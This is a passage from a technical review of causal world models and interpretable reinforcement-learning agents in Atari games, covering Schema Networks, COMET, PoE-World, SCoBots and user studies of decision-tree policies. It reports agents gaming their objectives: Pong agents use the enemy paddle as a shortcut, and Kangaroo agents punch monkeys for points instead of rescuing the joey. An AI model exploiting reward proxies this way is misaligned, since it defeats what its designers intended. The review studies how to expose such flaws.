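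Even the Seaquest result doesn't isolate the effect of the symbolic form, because the rules also add strategy. They state that a full submarine should surface, which the neural selector had to learn from the score. The other agents' results in the table suggest that this knowledge matters more than the symbolic form. SCoBots also have a symbolic policy, but they learn their strategy from reward, and they scored 0 in both simplified games. NUDGE and BlendRL, which follow much more detailed handwritten rules, kept or improved their scores, apart from a negligible drop for BlendRL in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues also attribute those two agents' results largely to hard-coded logic. This comparison is indirect, since the agents differ in many other ways and the SCoBots scores come from earlier publications. A neural selector trained to imitate the rules would have the strategy without the symbolic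 form, so testing one would separate the two explanations. Emunds and colleagues report no such experiment.

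## Causal models of how objects affect one another

NEXUS's neural selector, which failed in Seaquest without enemies, had no model of what each skill does. An agent with such a model could work out which actions still lead to reward after the game changes. The 2016 prototype by Garnelo and colleagues did almost no causal reasoning of this kind, but researchers have since tried to learn causal models of whole games, first as networks of conditions on objects and later as equations and program code.

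### Seeing and doing

A causal model predicts the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable in a system to a chosen value and is written do(X = x). Knowing which values tend to occur together isn't enough to predict that effect.

Suppose every room in a building has a lamp, a door and a hidden switch. When the switch is on, which is half the time, the lamp is lit and the door is open. When it is off, the lamp is dark and the door is shut. A relational learner that watches the building could find this rule:

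open(D) ← door(D), lamp(L), same_room(L,D), lit(L)

The rule works for any number of rooms and is never wrong on the recorded data. But if someone lights a lamp by hand, the door doesn't move.

A causal Bayesian network captures the difference. It has an arrow from each cause to each direct effect, and the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable. For the switch S, lamp L and door D, this gives

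P(S, L, D) = P(S) · P(L|S) · P(D|S)

Predicting the effect of an intervention on the lamp requires deleting the lamp's own factor and keeping the others, which leaves P(S) · P(D|S). The probability that the door is open is 1 given a lit lamp, but 0.5 after do(L = lit).

The rule is relational and readable, but it is still only a correlation. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) makes the same point about Pong, where a symbolic agent, like a neural one, can track the enemy's paddle instead of the ball.

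### Schema Networks

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built an agent that learns how the objects in a game affect one another and then uses that knowledge to plan. The agent receives parsed entities rather than raw pixels. In the Breakout experiments, each pixel of a brick, paddle, wall or ball was a separate entity, labelled with one of 53 possible parts.

A schema is a list of conditions joined by "and". If they all hold now, some attribute becomes true, or a reward arrives, at the next time step. The conditions can concern an entity, its neighbours within a fixed radius, and the agent's action:

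reward at t+1 ← ball touches brick at t, brick is red at t

Like a relational rule, a schema applies to any entities that fit, at any position and time. Several schemas can predict the same event, and the program combines them with "or":

P(event) = 1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)⋯

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the probabilities that each schema's conditions hold. This keeps different causes of one event apart. An object stays where it is unless some schema predicts that it will move.

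#### Learning the conditions

The program turns recorded play into a table with a row for each entity at each time step and a column for each possible condition. It then looks for a small set of schemas that predicts the outcome, by minimising

(share of wrong predictions) + C · (total number of conditions)

where C sets the price of complexity. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the program adds one schema at a time. Using linear programming, it looks for a schema that never predicts the event wrongly and that explains many of the cases still unexplained. It then strips out every condition that the schema can do without. A simplified example has three candidate conditions:

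| Ball touches brick | Brick is red | Wall next to brick | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

Touching and redness together always predict the reward correctly, so the wall is unnecessary. Touching alone would wrongly predict a reward in the third row, and redness alone would do so in the fourth.

If every red brick in training stood next to a wall and no other brick did, "touching and next to a wall" would fit the data as well as a condition based on colour, and nothing in the objective would favour colour. The method finds predictive conditions, which are the causes only if the training data separate the candidates. In one experiment, Kansky and colleagues separated them by putting good and bad bricks in random positions. The agent also took occasional random actions, which are interventions on its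 own paddle.

#### Planning backwards from reward

To plan, the program runs the schemas forward over a fixed number of steps and marks the rewards that might be reachable. It then picks the earliest one and works backwards. For example, a reward at step 12 might require the ball to touch a brick at step 11, which requires the paddle to be under the ball at step 6, which requires moving left now. If the program can't find a consistent set of actions, it tries the next reward.

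The backward search also checks the forward pass, which overestimates what is reachable. If an object can move to A or to B, the forward pass marks both places as reachable, so it also marks as reachable a reward that requires the object to be in both at once. Once the program has a plan for the reward, it looks for a version that avoids as many penalties as possible.

#### The Breakout variations

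The main baseline was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a neural method that learns action probabilities from many games played in parallel. One version received only the image. The other also received extra channels that marked the shapes in the image and the parts of the paddle. These are the average scores without any training on the variation:

| Variation | Schema Network | A3C, image and entities | A3C, image only |
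|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | 36.33 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Offset Paddle (a few pixels higher) | 41.42 | 11.10 | 0.60 |
| Middle Wall (wall in mid-screen) | 35.22 | 8.00 | 9.55 |
| Random Target (bricks reappear elsewhere when hit) | 21.38 | 6.88 | 6.83 |
| Juggling (three balls, no bricks) | −0.11 | −17.52 | −39.35 |
| Half Negative Bricks (bad bricks all on one side) | 5.77 | 1.55 | −3.80 |

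Kansky and colleagues also tested Progressive Networks, which freeze the network trained on an old task and connect a new one to it. They report only a learning curve, for the Middle Wall variation. After pretraining on 100,000 frames, the Progressive Network needed considerable further training on the variation, while the Schema Network played well from the start without learning anything new.

Some details of the comparison favour A3C. Except in Half Negative Bricks, its scores average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's average all five. A3C also trained on twice as many frames, 200,000 of Standard Breakout against 100,000 of a smaller version. But 200,000 frames is very little for a neural agent. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) later reported a test on Pong in which PPO needed over a million steps to overtake a symbolic agent. Without a score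 for A3C on Standard Breakout, it is unclear whether A3C failed to transfer what it had learned or had learned little in the first place.

The results for Half Negative Bricks are more informative because both agents trained until they stopped improving. The Schema Network and the better A3C differ by 4.2 points there, with spreads of 4.3 and 6.4 points.

The entity channels helped A3C in Offset Paddle and Juggling but made almost no difference in Middle Wall and Random Target. Better input therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the schemas, or from planning with any model of the game. A neural network that predicted the next state from the same entities, combined with a planner, would help separate these explanations, but Kansky and colleagues didn't test one.

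The variations also keep the physics of the original game, so they test whether an agent can make new plans under rules it already knows. A planner with a correct model should do this well. The rules are deterministic, which the learning method requires because it can't handle identical situations with different outcomes.

### What watching cannot settle

In the building with the hidden switches, three causal models fit the observations perfectly: the lamp opens the door, the door lights the lamp, or something else controls both. More observation would not help, because all three models predict the same observations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, that observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

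Extra assumptions can narrow the set of causal models that fit the data. Effects don't precede causes, for example, so a lamp that lights after a door opens can't have caused it to open. But if the lamp lights a second before the door opens, a shared switch could still explain both. Interventions are a more dependable way to identify causes. An agent that acts at random intervenes on its own controls, which is why reinforcement learning can discover what the joystick does, but the agent doesn't intervene directly on the enemy's paddle.

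Dillies and colleagues ran into this problem with COMET, a program that extracts the rules of Atari games from the console's memory. COMET works as follows:

1. It records the screen, the memory and the actions while someone plays.
2. It detects the objects and finds simple equations that link their properties to memory cells, such as "ball height = cell i − 14".
3. It finds equations for how those cells change, such as "cell i increases by cell j at each step". If an equation contains a new cell, COMET analyses that cell too.
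4. A language model names the cells. In this example, it identified cell j as the ball's vertical speed.

COMET needed only one game of about 8,000 steps, played by a person, to find the memory cells that hold the objects' positions in Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a road. But some of its rules were wrong. Its rule for the enemy's paddle in Pong was that the paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, when it actually moves towards the ball's position. The two rules agree in the vast majority of frames, and COMET selects the simpler one. In Freeway, its rule for the cars' movement included a cell that had the value −1 throughout the game. When the researchers changed this cell by hand, the cars' speed stayed the same.

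The data contained every byte of the game's memory, so nothing relevant was missing, but COMET could not change the ball's speed and observe the enemy. Dillies and colleagues plan to add such interventions. They also suggest letting a language model choose the most sensible rule, which would bring in human knowledge about games. They report no scores for agents that use the extracted models, so the "better decisions" in their title are still a prediction.

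### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to cope with many changes to its environment. Their agent makes a decision to maximise a utility, and its regret δ is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention applies a fixed function to one variable, for instance by setting a lamp to "lit" or moving an object three cells to the right. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

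Their theorem states that if the agent's regret is at most δ for every such mixture, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its possible error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent can bet that a door is open, winning 1 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't, or decline and get 0. It can't see the room. With probability q someone forces the lamp on, and otherwise someone forces the door shut. If p is the probability that the door is open after do(lamp = lit), the expected value of betting is

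q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

A perfect agent therefore starts betting when q exceeds 1/(2p). If the lamp opens the door, p is 1 and the agent starts betting at q = 0.5. If a hidden switch controls both, p is 0.5 and the agent never has a reason to bet. In that case, an agent that mistook the correlation for a cause would bet at q = 0.6 and lose 0.4 on average. An observer who varies q and watches the agent can work out p, and so learn how the door responds to the lamp. The observer can work out the rest of the causal graph by repeating such tests with other variables.

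The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that determine its utility. Betting on a door qualifies, but opening one doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that some change would make a different decision best.
- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on all environment variables, including hidden ones.
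- The environment isn't finely tuned so that a variable's influence cancels out, for example by changing only the spread of the utility and never its average.

The condition about decisions excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this condition and applies its version to sequential tasks with incomplete observations.

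The theorem's demand for success under every intervention is much harder to meet. Agents that stack twice as many blocks or park in a tighter space have handled only a few changes of one kind. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a narrower range of interventions would still imply some causal knowledge, though less.

The result assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that adapts without this information has a harder task and must have learned at least as much.

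### Many goals in one environment

A companion result concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

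|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again gives the agent a choice and observes its first move. For example, the agent might choose between trying an action ten times with the goal that it works at most k times, and trying it ten times with the goal that it works more than k times. If the action works 70% of the time, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The switch gives an estimate near 0.65, and longer goals give finer estimates. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.105 with n = 51 and about 0.053 with n = 201. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 201 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition exists.

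A model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's policy only if the agent is competent at longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

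This theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. The transition probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, but they usually don't determine whether one variable causes another within the same time step. An agent could reach every goal in the building without knowing whether the lamp controls the door, as long as nobody rewires the room. An agent therefore needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to cope with new goals.

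*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions to allow stochastic policies and performance measured on average, and proves related results for agents that observe only part of the state. Even perfect performance does not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose the "left" and "right" buttons each open a door half the time, and the agent pressed left and the door stayed shut. If one hidden coin flip decides the outcome for both buttons, right would have failed too. If the coin flip instead decides which one of the buttons works, right would have succeeded. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

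### Causal content without symbols

The proofs of these theorems treat the agent as a black box, so they don't favor agents with explicit causal graphs, although people sometimes read them that way. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the method as querying a mapping from known tasks or environments to policies. A neural network, a set of rules or an enormous lookup table would each contain the information in a causal model if it produced the right choices. That information need not be written in symbols, and no part of the network has to correspond to an arrow in a graph. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model to plan.

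The theorems imply that a symbolic agent whose rules express only correlations must fail under some intervention, however readable the rules are. Symbolic form is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. It could still make causal knowledge easier to learn from limited data, or easier for people to check, but those are empirical questions. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will succeed because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify.

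Plain networks can acquire some causal skills. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta et al., 2019) demonstrated this early on with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and learns how to learn in a new one. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the resulting agents drew causal inferences from observational data, chose informative interventions and made counterfactual predictions. This is consistent with the limits on passive data, because experience with many related tasks can supply assumptions about which causal structures are likely.

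*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of an explicit graph by comparing predictive models with and without the correct causal graph, trained on matched data. The graph made no difference to errors outside the training distribution when the models could observe everything, but it helped when observations were incomplete and when the layout changed. Interventions in the training data also helped the models handle more agents.

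### World models written as code

Language models can also build an explicit model of a game by writing a simulator for it. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. If a prediction contradicts the agent's experience, the language model revises the program. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find a route to a reward in it. If the route fails in the real environment, the language model corrects the code using what the agent learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that once the program is written, running it needs no further calls to the language model.

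Tang and colleagues found that WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning in gridworlds and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. But WorldCoder searches for one program that explains everything, which is harder in a complicated game.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives a velocity of −2. Each expert assigns probabilities to the next value of an object's attribute, and the model multiplies them:

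P(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ ⋯

The weights θ come from fitting the product to recorded play, and the program deletes experts with low weights. For example, the expert for moving left might give velocities of −2, 0 and 2 the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while an expert for walls, with twice the weight, gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001, so the model predicts with 88% probability that the player stands still. Experts that don't concern velocity give every value the same probability and don't affect the result.

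#### Transfer in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the agent a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game, then altered the games. The altered Pong has three balls and three enemies, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge has a different map with more ladders and skulls. The agent started each altered game with the model from the original and no new demonstration. A Pong score is the player's points minus the enemy's, and fetching the key in Montezuma's Revenge earns 100 points.

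| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's scores dropped very little in the altered games, and it was the only agent that ever fetched the key. But it lost badly at Pong, where PPO became much better with enough training. The two code-writing agents could practise for up to 3,000 steps before the test, so their scores don't strictly measure zero-shot transfer. PPO appears to have trained directly on each altered game, so its scores measure learning speed more than transfer.

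The scores of 100 also don't reflect some failures. In a separate count, the planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts in Montezuma's Revenge and 4 of 9 in the altered version. Without extra constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, it succeeded in only 2 of 9 in each. These constraints barely changed the model's accuracy, which was low anyway. The model predicted the whole next observation correctly in 31% of random test frames in the original game. Planning evidently doesn't require a perfect model, but some errors harm it far more than others.

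WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had under 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and sometimes included the ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have. A language model's background knowledge can therefore add false causes to a world model as well as true ones.

PoE-World received its objects from OCAtari, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game. They didn't address how to learn reward functions. They caution that splitting a model into small parts is separate from writing it in code, since programs can be monolithic and neural networks can have separate parts. Their comparison with WorldCoder therefore supports splitting the model, but it doesn't show that code transfers better than a neural model built from similar parts and given the same objects.

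#### Whether the model has to be code

Later systems extend the approach. *One Life to Learn* (2025) learns the rules of an environment from unguided exploration without rewards. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses a language model to propose causal links between random variables, and *Mind-Studio* (2026) lets a language model preview each action in a program it has written for an Atari game.

Good results for such agents don't show how much the code contributes. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), tree search with programs that predicted every tested move correctly beat the same language model choosing its own moves 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. The winner had both a program and a search algorithm, so either could be responsible.

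Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested more directly what code contributes. He compared four versions of one agent on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent must discover each game's rules and goal by playing. The simplest version kept a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, the third received reminders to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to check the program by replaying every recorded move. All four versions could write and run short scripts.

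With GPT-5.5, the agent that wrote its model in words did better than the one that had to maintain a program, at both levels of reasoning effort. The version with replay checks did best in every setting, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version without a required program completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This model came out after the games, and Rodionov didn't test it on unpublished ones, so its scores may not carry over to new games.

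The replay check requires the program to reproduce every recorded observation exactly. It catches many errors, but Rodionov notes that passing it does not show that the program is correct in situations the agent hasn't met. The false rule about the lamp and the door would also pass until the recorded observations included someone lighting a lamp by hand.

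## Whether people understand the resulting agents better

The main practical argument for readable policies is that a person who reads one may notice a false rule that a replay check missed. The best example comes from Pong.

### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which later studies used as a symbolic baseline. In a concept bottleneck, all the information behind a decision has to pass through a layer of quantities that people can understand. SCoBots work in three steps:

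1. An extractor lists the objects in recent frames with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In the experiments, OCAtari read this list from the game's memory.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relational concepts from the list, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects along one axis.
3. A decision tree tests these concepts and chooses the action. To get the tree, the researchers train a small neural network with PPO and copy it with VIPER.

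Every test in the tree therefore uses a named quantity. In one Skiing state, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and the enemy's paddles and largely ignored the ball. This puzzled the researchers until they looked at how the enemy moves. The game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers, which makes the enemy's paddle the more reliable cue. In normal games, this shortcut does not hurt the agent's performance.

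To test the explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. An agent that watches the ball should cope with this. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did pixel agents trained with PPO and DQN. The tree described a SCoBot and gave no direct evidence about pixel agents, so the researchers needed the altered game to show that the pixel agents had the same flaw.

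Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by removing the enemy from the object list. The resulting agent played well whether or not the enemy was visible. It can win without knowing where the enemy is by hitting steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach.

Part of this convenience comes from the object list, which would also let someone blank out the enemy's pixels and train an ordinary network on the rest. The tree's contribution was to show which object to remove.

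In Kangaroo, SCoBots and pixel agents both tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than climbing up to rescue the joey. SCoBots completed the level when given an extra reward for getting closer to the joey. This example is a weaker argument for reading decision trees than the Pong one, because anyone who watches a few games of Kangaroo can see the problem, while the Pong agent looked fine in normal play.

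Making the policies readable did not reduce performance much. SCoBots at least matched pixel agents in all nine Atari games tested and did slightly better in five, though they had almost perfect object lists and human guidance about which concepts to use. Without the relational concepts, the trees got worse in six games. Neural agents with the same object lists were significantly affected only in Seaquest, because a network can compute distances itself.

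Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut in an agent they had designed. Their experiments don't address how often other people would notice such a flaw.

### Why importance maps missed it

An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the pixel agents in Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write that this "lures external viewers" into thinking that the agent attends to everything relevant. A map can show that the enemy's paddle matters, but not that the agent uses it as a substitute for the ball. Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the game can expose such shortcuts explicitly.

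Saliency maps help people more when the agent relies on a cue that a sensible player would ignore. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched videos of a Breakout agent that had overfitted to "hint" pixels added to the screen. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the agent mainly used the ball, while with them 67.7% correctly identified the hint pixels.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which people predicted the moves of a Pacman agent. People who saw maps of the important objects predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly, and people who saw plain screenshots predicted 56.5%. The difference was not significant.

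### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so researchers usually judge readability by some property of the policy. Lipton's two senses of simulatability require different measures. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

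Ordinary code would distort both measures because it hides much of the work in optimised library functions. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that spells out every operation in order. One of their examples is for MountainCar, where a weak car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley:

left = 0.969 · position − 30.830 · velocity + 0.575

no push = −0.205 · position + 22.592 · velocity − 0.63

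right = −0.763 · position + 8.237 · velocity + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest value. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, the values are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the car pushes left. At velocity 0.02 they are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. In both cases it pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up the swing. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same readability scores even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

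Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four types: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and very small neural networks. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by time, but when judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had suggested.

A small neural network gave the best balance of reward and readability in LunarLander, while a tree did in Pong, so no type of policy was best on every task. Making a policy more readable did not always reduce its reward. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game, perhaps because simplicity prevents overfitting. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of state variables was the best predictor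 of how readable a good policy could be.

About 35,000 of these policies were for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, and only about 400 were for Atari games. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about small problems than about the games in which most symbolic agents compete.

The proxies also miss some of what makes a policy hard for people to understand. A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it checks which of two numbers is larger, but most people find the multiplication harder. Similarly, a tree that tests "feature 12" takes about as long to run as one that tests "distance to the ball", though the second is easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues support their proxies by noting that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which mostly concerned classifiers. They did not test the proxies with new readers.

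Kohler and colleagues also question an older proxy for interpretability, the time needed to verify a policy. Bastani and colleagues had verified trees much faster than neural networks, but the two require different software, so the times partly reflect the quality of the tools. When Kohler and colleagues compared only neural networks, using one tool, verification time did rise steeply with network complexity.

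### Pruning a tree

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compare three ways to make distilled trees easier to read by shrinking them. The trees start with up to 1,024 leaves. One method limits the depth, and another removes splits where almost all the examples have the same action. The third, which did best in most tasks, removes a batch of the branches that the agent visits least often and then runs the policy again. If the reward has dropped too far, the program restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which leaves behaviour unchanged.

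These are some of the steps for the version of LunarLander with continuous controls:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The spread is between 90 and 160 points, so the recovery at 32 leaves may be partly luck. Still, a tree with 3% of the original leaves kept most of the reward. In a balanced tree, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 cuts the total number of tests by 97% but only halves the number per decision. Pruning therefore helps someone reading the whole policy much more than someone tracing a single action.

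Removing rarely visited branches is risky because some may handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic therefore check the reward, but this can only protect against emergencies that occur in the test episodes. Test games had missed the losing case in Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong.

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves in a tree and leave user studies to future work. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear attributes can be easier to understand than a smaller one.

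### What people were asked to do

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticized claims about the readability of tree policies for lacking human experiments. A few researchers have since run experiments with people, mostly on narrow questions.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) studied how well people could follow a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. SILVER turns a trained network into a simpler policy. In this version, a convolutional network first compresses the screen into 16 numerical features. The program then computes each feature's Shapley value, which is the change in the policy's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

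Suppose there are only two features, A and B, and the policy goes left with probability 0.5 when neither is known, 0.7 when only A is known, 0.6 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are. Learning A adds 0.2 if A comes first and 0.3 if A comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for B is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

SILVER sorts the visited states into one cluster per action according to these values. It then looks for a state on the boundary between each pair of clusters and labels it with the network's action. With nine actions there are 36 pairs, so SILVER fits the tree to just 36 labelled states.

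The 30 participants all had training in reinforcement learning. In four trials, they received a game state and the tree and had to infer the tree's action. Qian and Zhao recorded accuracy and response time, and at the end the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, describe a similar study with 50 participants and print the four questions. One of them gives feature 2 as 6187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6892.513. These features and magnitudes fit the tree in the SILVER paper, which leads to the answer as follows:

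1. Feature 12 is at most 14173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6694.608, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can answer this question without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man. A correct answer shows that the person can follow the tree, but they might have no idea whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The features have no known meaning, which both papers list as a limitation, so the tree is simulatable but not decomposable in Lipton's terms. In LunarLander, *ReShap* uses physical quantities such as vertical speed, so a reader can at least judge whether the tests make sense.

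Qian and Zhao say their method substantially improves human understanding, but their study cannot support this because everyone in the comprehension task read the same kind of policy, which left nothing to compare. Both papers discuss the agents' scores at length but not how accurately the participants answered. Trust ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing whether the policy deserves trust. For example, the importance maps in Pong would probably have increased people's trust in an agent with a serious flaw.

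The best comparison between readable formats comes from *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), in which 231 people recruited online received a policy as a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text, and predicted what the agent would do. Overall, people given the tree got more than one more question right than either text group. But among people with little experience of computer science, those given one of the texts got about two more questions right than those given the tree. Participants also rated the program the hardest format to use. Readability therefore depends on the reader, and SILVER's participants, who were trained in reinforcement learning, are a poor guide to how the public would do.

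*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which participants received a policy for balancing a pole, in the form of a decision tree, a decision list or a simplified neural network, and predicted its action in five states. The network came with no explanation beyond its simplified form, so the study can compare trees with a network's raw arithmetic but not with a well-explained network.

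Studies of explained neural agents usually lack a symbolic agent for comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive either explanations of an agent's failures or no explanations, and neither group saw a symbolic agent. None of these studies compares a symbolic policy with a well-explained neural agent, which would test the claim that symbolic agents are easier to understand.

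### Is the tree faithful to the network?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes policies whose form makes them understandable from surrogates, which imitate an opaque policy. If a decision tree copied from a network then replaces it in choosing the agent's actions, as in SCoBots, the tree is by definition a correct description of the agent, even if it is a poor copy of the network. But if the network still chooses the actions and the tree only serves to explain them, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

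The usual measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. It can be low even when the surrogate plays well:

| Surrogate | Source | Fidelity | Return compared with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Ms. Pac-Man (PPO) | Qian and Zhao | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Tree, RoadRunner (DQN) | Qian and Zhao | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
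| Tree, LunarLander (DQN) | Qian and colleagues | 78.0% | 46% |
| Logistic regression, LunarLander (DQN) | Qian and colleagues | 73.0% | 198% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network, but fidelity should come first for someone who wants to understand it. The logistic regression that earns almost twice the network's return chooses a different action from the network in more than a quarter of all states. Ringer and Tokic reported a similar case in LunarLander, where the tree scored 233 and the network it imitated scored 149. Someone reading that tree would learn how to land well but might never learn why the network often landed badly.

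High fidelity can also be uninformative. For both Atari games in *ReShap*, the network trained with a third algorithm, A2C, always chose the same action, so a tree with a single leaf agreed with it perfectly.

Even near-perfect fidelity in a varied game would not guarantee that the tree bases its actions on the same features as the network. In Pong, the ball and the enemy's paddle are almost always at the same height, so a tree that follows the ball and one that follows the paddle would choose the same action in nearly every normal state. If the network follows the paddle but the distillation program happens to pick the ball, the tree would have high fidelity and still hide the flaw that a reader hopes to find. To tell the two trees apart, researchers would have to compare them with the network in states where the ball and the paddle are at different heights, such as those in the altered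 games.

Conversely, a person who used Bastani and colleagues' tree copy to explain the original network would have blamed the network for a mistake that only the tree makes.

The tree that people read can also represent a different policy from the tree that researchers score. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to a depth of three to keep them legible, but it reports fidelity and return for the full trees.

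### Finding plans inside a network

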